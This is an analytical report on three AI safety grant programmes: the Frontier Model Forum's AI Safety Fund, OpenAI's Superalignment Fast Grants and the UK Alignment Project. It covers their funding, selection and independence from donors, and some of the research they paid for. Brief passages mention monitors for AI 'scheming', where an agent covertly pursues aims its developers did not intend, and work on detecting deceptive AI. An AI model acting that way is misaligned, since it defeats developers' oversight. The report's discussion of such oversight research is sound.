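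The fund chose the 11 grants from more than 100 proposals. The recipients include four universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Toronto. The rest are specialist organisations. Apollo Research got a grant to build monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. These "black box" monitors rely on what an agent visibly does, without access to the model's internal workings. FAR.AI is studying a gap between safety and adversaries in language models. Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

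None of these titles suggests that the fund avoided subjects awkward for its donors. A good monitor for scheming, for example, might catch a donor's own product misbehaving. The call on agents also invited work on checking where synthetic media, such as AI-generated images and video, comes from, and the Forum lists synthetic content among the second round's topics, but none of the eleven project titles mentions it.

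Some grants awarded through open competition went to earlier recipients. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both won second-round grants, and both had finished projects for the fund in the first half of 2025, before those grants were awarded, so they must have been first-round recipients too. At most 21 organisations have therefore shared the 23 grants. Repeat awards are normal in a small field, and a team that has already delivered is less risky to fund. But repeat awards also give recipients a reason to stay on good terms with whoever runs the fund.

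### What the terms allowed

The cybersecurity and biosecurity calls offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, and Meridian expected to fund eight to ten projects across the two subjects, or more if the proposals were good enough. The call on AI agents capped budgets at $500,000, with no minimum. Academic laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could all apply. With the applicant's permission, the fund would also show strong proposals to other philanthropists, which could help because about nine in ten applicants would be turned away.

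All three calls limited projects to one year, which is long enough to write a set of test questions or run an experiment on how much AI helps people with a task. The limit doesn't suit doctoral students, whose work takes several years, and it rules out long-term studies of the same models or users. It also pushes researchers towards results that a company can use soon. When judging impact, evaluators were to consider whether the expected results could be implemented in real-world settings. That criterion is sensible for money meant to improve testing, but it would count against a project that might overturn the usual approach to safety in five years.

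Like the first round, the calls on cybersecurity and agents focused on deployed models. The biosecurity call also allowed research on applications of frontier models and on specialised biological design tools, and it invited methods for making open-weight models harder to modify for harmful purposes. Restricting cybersecurity and agent research to deployed models meant that outside researchers could start only after a company had decided to release a model. If a company finished a model in January, used it internally and released it in June, they could not start studying it until June.

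Limiting the grants to research on deployed models protects the independence of individual studies. Anyone can pay for access to a deployed model, so a researcher needs no special permission from the company and has no access to lose by publishing a critical result. Research on unreleased models would require the donors' cooperation on each project. But the restriction also keeps outsiders from studying models before release, when their findings could do the most good.

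Evaluators would also judge how a team planned to get feedback from other researchers and how the scientific community would validate its findings. They favoured open-source licences, but a team could argue for restricted access if its results might cause harm. This left the decision about openness largely to the researchers, at least when they applied.

The fund states in its calls that "The AISF is independent of its funders", and it added that critical views of those funders would not rule out a proposal. This may reassure potential applicants who have publicly criticized OpenAI or Google, but the protection is fairly limited. The fund still chooses the topics and has no obligation to pay for research that a donor might dislike. A rejected critic also could not easily prove that the fund had broken its promise, since more than 90 other applicants were rejected too.

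Applicants had to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign its standard grant agreement. The calls linked to these documents, which contained the detailed rules, but did not summarise them. It is unclear from the calls whether the policy applied to reviewers as well as applicants, or whether a team with a contract from one of the donors could apply. The calls give no donor a right to approve publications, but such a right, or a promise that none exists, would normally appear in the grant agreement.

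### The fund moves to the donors' own association

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it would wind down, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian had too few new contracts and blamed recent policy changes for making it harder for US nonprofits to raise money. It planned to lay off most of its staff, close by the end of September, and transfer some of its work to other organisations. By 13 June the Forum was taking enquiries about the AI Safety Fund at its own email address.

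This was reasonable as an emergency measure, because more than 100 applicants were waiting, the administrator was running out of money, and the Forum knew the fund better than anyone else. It is not clear how far Meridian had got in reviewing the proposals. If it had already ranked them, most of the second round could have been effectively independent, with the Forum only completing the paperwork; otherwise, the Forum chose the winners. In its announcement, the Forum mentions "a rigorous review process" but doesn't say who the reviewers were or when they did their work.

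The Forum's annual report lists six board members, one from each member firm. Four work for companies that gave money to the fund: Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic; Owen Larter, who runs frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; and Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI. The other two are Nicole Foster of Amazon and Polina Zvyagina of Meta. Judging by their titles, most of the six do policy work, so part of their job is to look after their company's position with governments. Research showing that the company's models are dangerous could make that harder.

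There is no evidence that any board member has interfered with a grant or even seen a proposal. But the board oversees the Forum, and its members' companies pay the fees that keep it running, so an administrator there doesn't need to be told which projects would cause trouble.

The claim that the fund is independent of its funders has therefore become much harder to defend. When Meridian wrote it, a separate organisation was receiving the proposals. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's web page for the fund described it as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". By August 2026 the Forum had changed the page to say that it managed the fund directly. The page still describes the fund as supporting "independent research", but that phrase refers to the researchers, not to whoever chooses them.

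It is unclear whether the other safeguards are still in place. The announcement of the second-round grants mentions neither the conflict-of-interest policy nor the advisory committee. The winners had applied under Meridian's terms, so the Forum may well have kept to them. If so, it could easily say so publicly, and the statement would be more useful if it also said whether board members can see or veto proposals.

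The Forum's plans for outside advice are not encouraging on this point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, an early description of the organisation, promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds to help guide its strategy. A 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board, with leaders from across the AI field. The version online in September 2026 no longer mentions it and names only the executive director and the operating board. The advisory board would have advised the whole Forum, not specifically the fund, but it could have given outsiders some view of how the Forum handles its conflicts.

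The Forum defends its closeness to developers by saying that it can draw on their technical and operational expertise. This argument has some force for research on dangerous capabilities, because developers see how people try to misuse their models, know which tests have become too easy, and can say what evidence would make them delay a release or add protections. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, much of which outsiders would never see. The Forum has also regularly brought together biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies to discuss tests and thresholds. A fund manager who attends those discussions is less likely to fund a test that nobody will use.

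Rivalry between the donors also offers some protection. Anthropic has no particular reason to shield OpenAI from an embarrassing study, and Google has none to shield Microsoft, so a single company would struggle to turn a pooled fund to its own advantage. Rivalry does not help where the companies' interests coincide. All of them might prefer research on how criminals could misuse a model to research on whether developers keep their own safety promises, or on how a regulator could force them to. The three calls asked only for technical work, and the eleven project titles fit that description. The same was true under Meridian, when the Forum described the fund's mission as aligned with its own mandate. The change of manager therefore did not create the agenda effect, though it did remove the organisation best placed to resist it.

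On balance, the Forum's argument is a good reason to ask developers what they know, but a weak reason to let their association run the fund. An independent administrator could consult the same experts and leave the decisions to people whom the companies don't pay. Meridian's original arrangement worked much like this, with company experts on an advisory committee.

The Forum still ran the fund in August 2026, more than a year after taking over. Its page for the fund listed two rounds of grants and no award since December 2025. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but it has not explained who will identify the bottlenecks or whether there will be another open call. If it goes back to inviting applicants, it will have even more control over this money than it had over the second round.

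### A virology test and other results

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It addresses the worry that an AI model could help someone with bad intentions do dangerous work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes the VCT as a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions for comparing models.

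The VCT tests whether a model can give practical advice on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Much of the difficulty in laboratory work is that experiments fail for reasons a textbook doesn't mention, but an experienced researcher can often look at the result and suggest what went wrong. A test of facts about viruses would be simpler, but facts are easy to look up, and a model can do well by repeating what it read in training. If a model can troubleshoot experiments, a novice might get from a chatbot some of the help that previously required a skilled colleague.

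The test has 322 questions, all about "dual-use" methods, which have legitimate medical uses but could also be misused. The questions combine text with original photographs and micrographs (pictures taken through a microscope). Original images are useful because a model is less likely to have seen them explained in its training data. Experts validated the questions so that a model's score does not depend on one author's opinion of the right answer.

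The tester gives the questions to a model, counts the correct answers, and ideally compares the result with that of human specialists. The comparison is essential because a model that answers fewer than half of the questions correctly can still be a concern if trained virologists do worse. A high score is also ambiguous, since the same advice would help a student working on a vaccine. It does show that the model has a capability the developer should protect, perhaps by having the model refuse certain requests or by checking who is asking.

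In May 2025 the Forum published a paper on biosafety thresholds, the points at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The VCT could affect what companies do because it is one way to measure whether a model has reached such a threshold, though each developer still decides for itself what score is too high. The Forum has made the dataset available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. It does not describe how particular developers have used the test, but the safety reports they publish with new models may do so.

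The fund's share of the credit is harder to determine. The Forum writes that it "supported" the development of the Virology Capabilities Test, but doesn't give the size of the grant or say whether SecureBio had other funding. An average first-round grant was about $333,000. If the test cost about that much, it was cheap for something every developer can use, and it is a good example of what a pooled fund can do. All developers gain from having the same test, but no single company has much reason to pay for one that also serves its competitors.

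Nemesys Insights worked on a related problem with bacteria. It started from the stages someone would have to go through to cause harm, and wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model gives dangerous help at any of them. The results can show a developer at which stage a model is most useful to an attacker, and so where to add protections first. In June 2025 the Forum wrote that the dataset and research papers were forthcoming, pending a review of whether the information itself could be hazardous, and it repeated those words in its annual report that December. The caution is justified for this subject, but it meant that other scientists could not yet check the work.

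The Forum's annual report describes results from only these two projects. The other ten first-round grants went to research in the same general areas, including ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI models. The second-round teams had only just received their awards and had at most one year, until about the end of 2026, to finish.

Both benchmarks have the same weakness: they measure what a model writes, not what a person can do with it. A novice might get excellent advice and still be too clumsy to follow it. To address this, the Forum funded a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The Forum doesn't say whether its share came from the AI Safety Fund, and in its annual report it distinguishes between supporting the fund and giving money to researchers directly. So the study may not belong in the fund's accounts, though it could explain part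 of the gap between the $9.2 million awarded and the $10 million "allocated".

The controlled study compared two groups of novices attempting the same multi-step laboratory procedure at a moderate level of biological containment. One group could use a leading AI model, while the other had only the internet. If the group with AI succeeded more often, the difference would estimate "uplift", the extra ability that the model gives. Without internet access for the control group, the study would measure the value of having any information at all, most of which is available from a search engine.

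A board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when they could be published. The Forum described the board as independent, and leaving the decision to an independent board is much better than leaving it to the companies whose products the study tests. But a board that can withhold dangerous details could also withhold a finding that outsiders need. One way to limit that risk would be to promise in advance to publish the size of the difference between the two groups, whatever it was, and let the board remove only the laboratory details.

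## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, two months after the AI Safety Fund launched, OpenAI announced its own $10 million grant programme for outside research on alignment. It dissolved the team behind the programme in May 2024, and does not seem to have published a list of the recipients or the total it paid them.

### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI used "superalignment" to mean keeping AI systems safe and under human control once they are much smarter than people. It believed such systems could arrive within ten years. To make chatbots behave, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This only works if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI gave the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated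 code, which no human could reliably judge to be safe to run.

The grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and were open to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. OpenAI also offered graduate students a one-year Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI did not mention API credits in the announcement, so the funding was apparently in cash.

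OpenAI set a deadline of 18 February 2024 and promised an answer within four weeks, by 17 March. It advised applicants to keep the main application short and to explain concretely what they would work on and why it mattered. It received about 2,700 applications. At 15 minutes each, reading them all once would take 675 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. A team could do that in four weeks, but it could not examine every proposal in depth. Fast reviews tend to favour people and ideas that the reviewers already know, which conflicts with the programme's aim of attracting newcomers. OpenAI didn't mention any outside reviewers in its announcement who might have corrected for this.

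At least one pair of researchers received a grant in April 2024, so OpenAI may have missed its own deadline by a few weeks, or the paperwork may have taken that long. The process was still far faster than the second round of the AI Safety Fund.

OpenAI's suggested topics included interpretability, with an "AI lie detector" as one possible use, and scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. The list also included honesty, resistance to attacks, better tests, and whether the reasoning a model writes down is what produced its answer.

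The first topic on the list, weak-to-strong generalisation, was OpenAI's own line of research. Experimenters have a small model supervise a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model, which does not exist yet. Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the large model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. The experimenters instead train the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. If the large model then scores 60%, it has probably just copied the small model. If it scores 75%, it has closed three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%, which suggests that a weak supervisor can bring out abilities it does not have itself.

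In OpenAI's own experiments, published as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), large models often did better than their small supervisors, and a simple addition to the training objective improved the results on most of the datasets. To learn when the method would work, OpenAI's researchers also studied how far the large model imitates its supervisor's mistakes. The analogy to human supervision is weakest here, because a person's mistakes may be nothing like a small model's. A large model might learn to ignore random errors but reproduce a prejudice that all its human teachers share.

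### Whose money it was

OpenAI launched the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" but did not disclose how much each was contributing. One online commenter claimed that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the grants. The commenter offered no evidence, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor the universities' award notices confirm the claim.

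The claim is plausible, since Schmidt was also a philanthropic donor to the AI Safety Fund. If it is right, OpenAI gave at most $5 million. But without a statement from either donor, only the joint total of $10 million is reliable, and it would be wrong to count all of it as OpenAI's own spending.

Schmidt's involvement did not necessarily make the programme more independent of OpenAI. A second donor can act as a check on the first by voting on applications or bringing in his own reviewers, but OpenAI described no such role for Schmidt. OpenAI's staff wrote the list of topics and dealt with the applicants.

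### What OpenAI asked of the recipients

OpenAI placed light conditions on the grants. In its answers to applicants' questions, it asked recipients for a brief email each quarter on their progress and expected them to publish their results, or otherwise make them public, at the end of the grant. It also said it would invite recipients to a Slack group and planned to hold office hours with its researchers.

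A quarterly email is about the least a funder can ask for. It gives OpenAI early news of results, so if a grantee found a serious flaw in one of its models, the company would have time to fix it or prepare a response. But a request for updates gives OpenAI no power to change a paper's conclusions or delay its publication.

Expecting grant recipients to publish their results is good for their independence. If a study turned out badly for OpenAI, the researcher could point out that OpenAI had asked for the results to be public. The expectation would be even better if it clearly covered failed experiments. A recipient could meet it with one successful paper and never mention four methods that didn't work, even though knowing about them could save other researchers months.

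The Slack group could have influenced the research more than either of these. It brought together the winners, OpenAI's researchers and other people working on alignment. This was valuable for newcomers to the field, because OpenAI's researchers had worked with frontier models and knew about unpublished experiments. But a group like this can also easily create an agenda effect. A doctoral student who keeps hearing which problems OpenAI's researchers find promising will probably drift towards them, even if nobody tells her to. The outsiders in the group were some protection against this, and OpenAI presented membership as an invitation, so a researcher who wanted to keep her distance could presumably have stayed away.

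Unlike with other recipients, OpenAI hoped to pay student fellows their computing money directly rather than through their universities, so that they could decide how to use it. This gave students unusual freedom from their supervisors, and it may have made the money go further, since many universities take a share of research grants for overheads. But it also left students with no intermediary between them and the company. The fellowship was for one year "in the first instance", and OpenAI hoped to continue the programme if it went well. A doctorate takes at least three years, so a student who wanted a second year of funding had some reason to keep OpenAI happy.

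### Who received the grants

The best figures on how many applicants were funded come from the recipients' employers. *Research Highlight*, a profile published by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, reports that 50 of 2,700 applicants received funding, and the University of Virginia gives the same numbers. That is a success rate of 1.9%, which fits the rate of "below 2%" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). All three institutions presumably got their information from OpenAI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but they had no obvious reason to misreport it.

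These notices and the acknowledgements in one paper identify at least four of the 50 awards:

- Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University won a joint grant for the theory behind weak-to-strong generalisation.
- Yu Meng of the University of Virginia received $200,000 to study how to train models on imperfect data.
- A group at Oxford under Philip Torr won a grant for interpretability research, which pays for the doctorate of Constantin Venhoff.
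- In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), an author identified by the initials RS acknowledges a Superalignment grant from OpenAI, along with support from Stanford Data Science.

Other recipients have probably thanked OpenAI in their papers, so a longer search could add names to this list, though it would be less likely to find the amounts. Meng's grant is the only one of the four with a published amount, $200,000, which is 2% of the $10 million. If each of the other three was worth at least the advertised minimum of $100,000, the four total at least $500,000, or 5%. This report has neither names nor amounts for the remaining 46 awards. Meng's university reports that the $200,000 was awarded, but not when or whether OpenAI paid it.

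Fifty awards of at least $100,000 each would total at least $5 million. If OpenAI awarded the whole $10 million, the average grant was $200,000, the same amount Meng received. Although OpenAI advertised grants of up to $2 million, at most two of the 50 recipients could have received that much within a $10 million budget, and the other 48 would then have averaged $125,000 each. A typical recipient could expect an amount closer to the cost of one or two junior researchers for a year.

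If all 2,700 applicants had asked for the minimum, their requests would have totaled $270 million, or 27 times the budget. Many applications were surely weak, because the form was short and required no experience in alignment. But even if only one in ten deserved support, OpenAI turned away more than 200 good projects.

### Two projects on imperfect supervision

Li and Arora's project was the closest of the four to OpenAI's own work. In TTIC's profile, Li discusses an experiment in which OpenAI had a model at about the level of GPT-2, from 2019, supervise the far more capable GPT-4 on language tasks. Training GPT-4 on the weaker model's answers alone did not bring out its full ability. Li and Arora proposed to work out why a strong model can outdo its weaker supervisor, and to design training methods that make better use of the effect. Theory is particularly useful here because nobody can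 yet test the case that matters most, people supervising a superhuman system. If the explanation depends on some property of the small model's errors, researchers can at least ask whether human errors share it.

Meng's project deals with a more ordinary version of the problem, which is that the training data people provide are often incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled. He planned to test ways for a model to pick out what is important from such data. He also wanted to study how training should change as human knowledge grows, and to compare training data made by people with data made by AI. If the AI-made data were as good, developers could rely less on human judgement, which is the part of RLHF that OpenAI expected to fail first.

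It is debatable how much of this is safety research. A method for learning from messy data would improve almost any model, including a purely commercial one, and Meng mentioned advancing AI capabilities as well as keeping systems aligned with human values. Much alignment research also improves models in general, and this is not a reason to reject the project. But OpenAI could benefit commercially from work it funded for the sake of safety.

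### What came out of Oxford

The Oxford award has the most visible results. Venhoff's research agenda was the core of the group's proposal, and he has since published at least two papers with Torr. Both are about "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

In the first, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to control this reasoning from inside the model. They used smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large R1 model, a process known as distillation. These models do several things more often than ordinary chatbots, such as expressing uncertainty or "backtracking", which means abandoning one approach and trying another.

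While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Venhoff and his co-authors collected reasoning chains for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the passages by type. For each type of behaviour, they then calculated

steering vector = average activation during the behaviour − average activation over the whole dataset

The result is a vector in the model's internal space that is associated with the behaviour. The last step was to add this vector to the model's activations, or subtract it from them, as the model worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made the model change its approach more often, and subtracting it made the model do so less often. The method also worked for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples, across three models of different sizes.

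This result could eventually be useful for supervision, because someone who can't follow every step of a model's reasoning may still want to make it more cautious. But the experiment measured only how much of the text showed each behaviour, and more doubt in the text may not mean doubt about the right things. GPT-4o's labels contained some errors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, and it was unclear whether the results would carry over to models that had learned to reason by trial and error instead of by imitation.

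In the second paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied that difference directly. They asked what a thinking model has learned that its "base model", the version before this extra training, did not already know. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the answer. Whenever the thinking model would have chosen a different next word, its activations determine which kind of reasoning step should come next, and a steering vector pushes the base model to take that step. If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the thinking model, the base model probably already had the necessary skills and only needed to know when to use them.

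The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (thinking score − base score)

On a set of school mathematics problems, for instance, one large base model scored 69.5%, the thinking model made from it 97.2%, and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid had closed about 94% of the gap. Over three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. In these cases, steering about 5% to 12% of the words and word fragments the model produced was enough. When the team replaced the steering vectors with random ones, the hybrids did worse than the base models, so the improvement depended on the particular vectors used.

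For distilled models, the paper gives an average of 11%, but its detailed results suggest that this includes a ninth model with mixed training. Without that model, the average is about 8%. Both figures are far below 76%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure could also mean that their steering method works poorly on distilled models. All the tests were in mathematics, so it is too early to extend the conclusion to other kinds of reasoning.

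If the conclusion holds more widely, it would be relevant to safety testing, because a base model might already contain a dangerous skill that it rarely uses, and a little reinforcement learning could bring it out. The paper itself has more to offer on efficiency. The researchers hope their findings will help developers get reasoning out of base models more cheaply, which is again as much a commercial benefit as a safety one.

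It is uncertain how much of this OpenAI paid for. In the second paper, which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, the authors thank MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, for supporting the research and don't mention OpenAI. The grant was for Venhoff's doctorate, so it probably paid for some of his time, but that isn't enough to call either paper a product of the Fast Grants. OpenAI's share of the funding for the governance paper is also unclear, since its authors list Google, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy as funders too.

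The Oxford group shows little sign of having tailored its research to its donor. It studied models from DeepSeek and other developers whose weights are public, because the work required access to a model's activations, which OpenAI does not give outsiders for its leading models. A grant in API credits would have been nearly useless for the central experiments. Because of this choice of models, the findings could hardly embarrass OpenAI, so the papers don't show how the company would have reacted to bad news about its own products.

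### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in mid-2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The announcement of the grants lists both men among the contributors.

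By then OpenAI had chosen at least some of the recipients, and it appears not to have cancelled the awards. The best evidence is Oxford's notice of 13 November 2024, six months after the team ended, which describes the grant as newly won and Venhoff's funding as still to come. This doesn't prove that OpenAI paid every instalment to all 50 recipients, but if it had broken all 50 funding agreements, some recipients would probably have complained publicly, and there is no sign that any did.

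The departures put the rest of the offer at greater risk than the money. OpenAI could still pay the grants, but conversations with its researchers depended on who worked in the alignment department, and the people most interested in a recipient's work may well have left. OpenAI does not seem to have explained publicly who took over the programme, who read the quarterly emails, or whether the office hours took place. Losing this support would have mattered little to an experienced professor, but the advice may have been nearly as valuable to a newcomer as the money.

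OpenAI also seems not to have held a second round. It returned to alignment funding in February 2026 with its gift to the UK-led Alignment Project, a fund it does not run. Two months later it announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) calls "a pilot program". That description suggests the company did not see it as a continuation of the fellowship it had offered students in 2023.

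OpenAI broke no commitment by stopping, since it had never promised a second round. But the programme was closely tied to a single team, and a new head of research had no obligation to continue it. An outside administrator that already held several years of funding would have been better protected against a change of strategy at OpenAI, though Meridian's collapse shows that administrators can fail too. The students were the most exposed. Unless OpenAI renewed their fellowships without announcing it, a doctoral student who started on one in 2024 would have had to find another funder after a year, with most of the thesis still to write.

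## The UK-led Alignment Project, a public fund with company money

The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, when OpenAI joined, the total had reached £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects. A public body draws up the shortlist and convenes the reviewers, so the project has a better claim to independence than the AI Safety Fund. But the rules for applicants leave individual donors more room to influence the grants than one would expect of a public fund.

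### Whose money it is

The Alignment Project has 16 listed backers. Five are public bodies: the institute itself, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, handles Canada's contribution. Four are companies, and the other six are philanthropic or venture funders, including Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded.

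The official announcements put a figure on only three contributions.

| Backer | Joined | Announced contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million, for Canadian research |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | No amount given |
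| Microsoft | February 2026 | No amount given |
| UK and Australian public bodies | Both dates | No separate amounts given |
| Philanthropic and venture funders | Both dates | No separate amounts given |

OpenAI gave nearly half of the £12 million that the fund gained in February. The other £6.4 million may have come from Microsoft, the Australian institute and three smaller backers, which joined at the same time. The UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names both companies in its headline but gives a sum only for OpenAI, so Microsoft's share could be most of the £6.4 million or almost none of it.

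Anthropic's contribution is also unclear. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) reports that the fund would offer researchers computing resources from both AWS and Anthropic, but the institute's guidance for applicants mentions only AWS. The project's website now offers API credits as well as cloud computing, which would be consistent with Anthropic or OpenAI donating use of their models. If so, some of the company support is worth less than its list price, for the same reasons as other credits.

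It isn't clear whether the headline total includes the AWS credits. The UK government's launch press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), lists them as one of three kinds of support the project offers, alongside grants and venture capital. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes them as an addition to the £15 million. If the total includes the credits, the fund may have started with only £10 million in other support, and OpenAI and AWS together account for up to 39% of the £27 million. If it doesn't, the known company share is OpenAI's 21%. Any support from Anthropic and Microsoft would add to either percentage.

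Computer Weekly's *International AI Alignment effort tackles unpredictability* called the original £15 million "government funding", but the institute told applicants that a coalition of partners was paying. British taxpayers may well have supplied most of it, but without a breakdown, roughly £16 million to £21 million of the fund can't be attributed to any donor.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

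Applicants began with a short expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, limited them to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on deliverables and a timeline, and 200 on the budget. They could also list up to five earlier pieces of work. The call was open for six weeks, until 10 September 2025, and drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

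The institute first checked that applicants were eligible. Its "research sponsors", experts who would later help the shortlisted teams, then judged the proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver. A proposal had to pass all five criteria. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results, or about 115 proposals a day if the sponsors waited until the call had closed. They could have started earlier, but academics tend to apply close to the deadline.

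The 101 shortlisted teams each had four weeks to turn their idea into a full application, with a research sponsor who could comment on the scope, methods, risks and budget. This is unusually generous help, and it probably benefited people from other fields most. An economist with a good idea about incentives may not know which parts of the alignment problem are already well studied, and a sponsor can tell her before she spends a year on them.

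Sponsors could not then sit on the final assessment panel. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that people who have helped to write a proposal tend to become advocates for it. A separate panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" made the decisions. The institute's February announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, instead refers to expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which is presumably the same board.

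About 13% of applicants made the shortlist, and 59% of the shortlisted teams won a grant. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%, roughly four times that of the Superalignment Fast Grants. The 60 projects came from eight countries.

The institute's research sponsors did most of the selecting. At least 740 applications failed, about 94% of them in the first stage, which the sponsors judged. The independent panel eliminated only 41 proposals from the sponsors' shortlist. This is a sensible way to handle 800 applications, since few outside experts would read them all. Separating sponsors from judges is a good rule, but here it covered only a small part of the selection. Rejected applicants got no individual feedback, so most never learned which of the five criteria they had missed.

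The rules suited established researchers better than students. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the host institution. Most doctoral students therefore couldn't lead a project, but they could join a team. Independent researchers could apply and have the institute pair them with an organisation to manage the grant. The institute warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of earlier research in the field.

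### Available or awarded

The AI Security Institute has given two different accounts of the £27 million. In February 2026 it described this sum as the total funding "available", and the government used the same word. By 13 August 2026 the institute stated on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it had awarded over £27 million to "over 60 projects" in the first round alone.

Both could be true if the institute committed the whole fund to the first round. The change from 60 projects to "over 60" might mean it added a few after February. But in February it was still planning a second round for the summer, which would have needed new money if the first had used everything. Alternatively, somebody updating the website may have reused the headline figure.

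It is plausible that the full £27 million went to the 60 projects, because the average would be £450,000 and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. But the February announcement gives no individual grant amounts to confirm this, and some of the £27 million may be credits or venture investment. The amount awarded is probably no more than about the £27 million announced.

The sum paid out by August was almost certainly much lower. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. For example, a £450,000 project that started on 1 March 2026 and runs for 18 months would receive £25,000 a month if the payments were equal. By mid-August the team would have received five payments, or £125,000, and its university would have been covering the current month's salaries. A large university can do this easily, but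 a small nonprofit may have to borrow or ask for an advance.

### What a donor can decide

OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process, and the dates support this. Shortlisted teams had to submit full applications in October 2025, four months before OpenAI joined, so the company would have had to reopen a finished review to change the ranking.

OpenAI says that Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs philanthropic programmes, "is supporting the grant's administration". That could mean holding the money, drawing up contracts, paying the teams, or some combination. Renaissance Philanthropy is also listed as a backer, without an amount, so it is unclear whether it gave its own money or is listed because it handles OpenAI's. An intermediary is useful if it spares researchers from dealing with the company at all. OpenAI hasn't said whether this arrangement does that,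 or which projects its £5.6 million pays for.

The project's general rules are less reassuring than OpenAI's own promise. In its guidance for the first round, the AI Security Institute told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that final decisions would follow from these reviews. It repeated this in *How to apply* on the project's website. The rule makes no exception for companies. Anthropic and AWS were backers from the start, so the rules allowed either to score the proposals and support the ones it liked, though there is no evidence that either did.

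A funder can direct its own contribution to the project, as Canada did. The Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for Canadian research under the project, provided through CIFAR. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the money went to four projects at Canadian universities, each with C$165,000 for one year and a possible extension for a second. The first year costs C$660,000. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so Canada would have to find more money or choose among them.

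The Alignment Project is closer to a shared application system, in which some funders choose their own projects, than to a single fund from which an independent board pays everyone. Canada funded its own country's scientists, which nobody should object to a government doing. A company could in principle select projects in the same way, but by subject instead of nationality.

Having several backers limits the damage this could do. If Anthropic disliked a proposal to study Claude's weaknesses, for example, it could decline to pay for it, but the British government could still fund the work. Donors to this fund mostly control only their own share of the money, without the veto they would have in a company-run programme. This protection is weaker if the public money runs out first.

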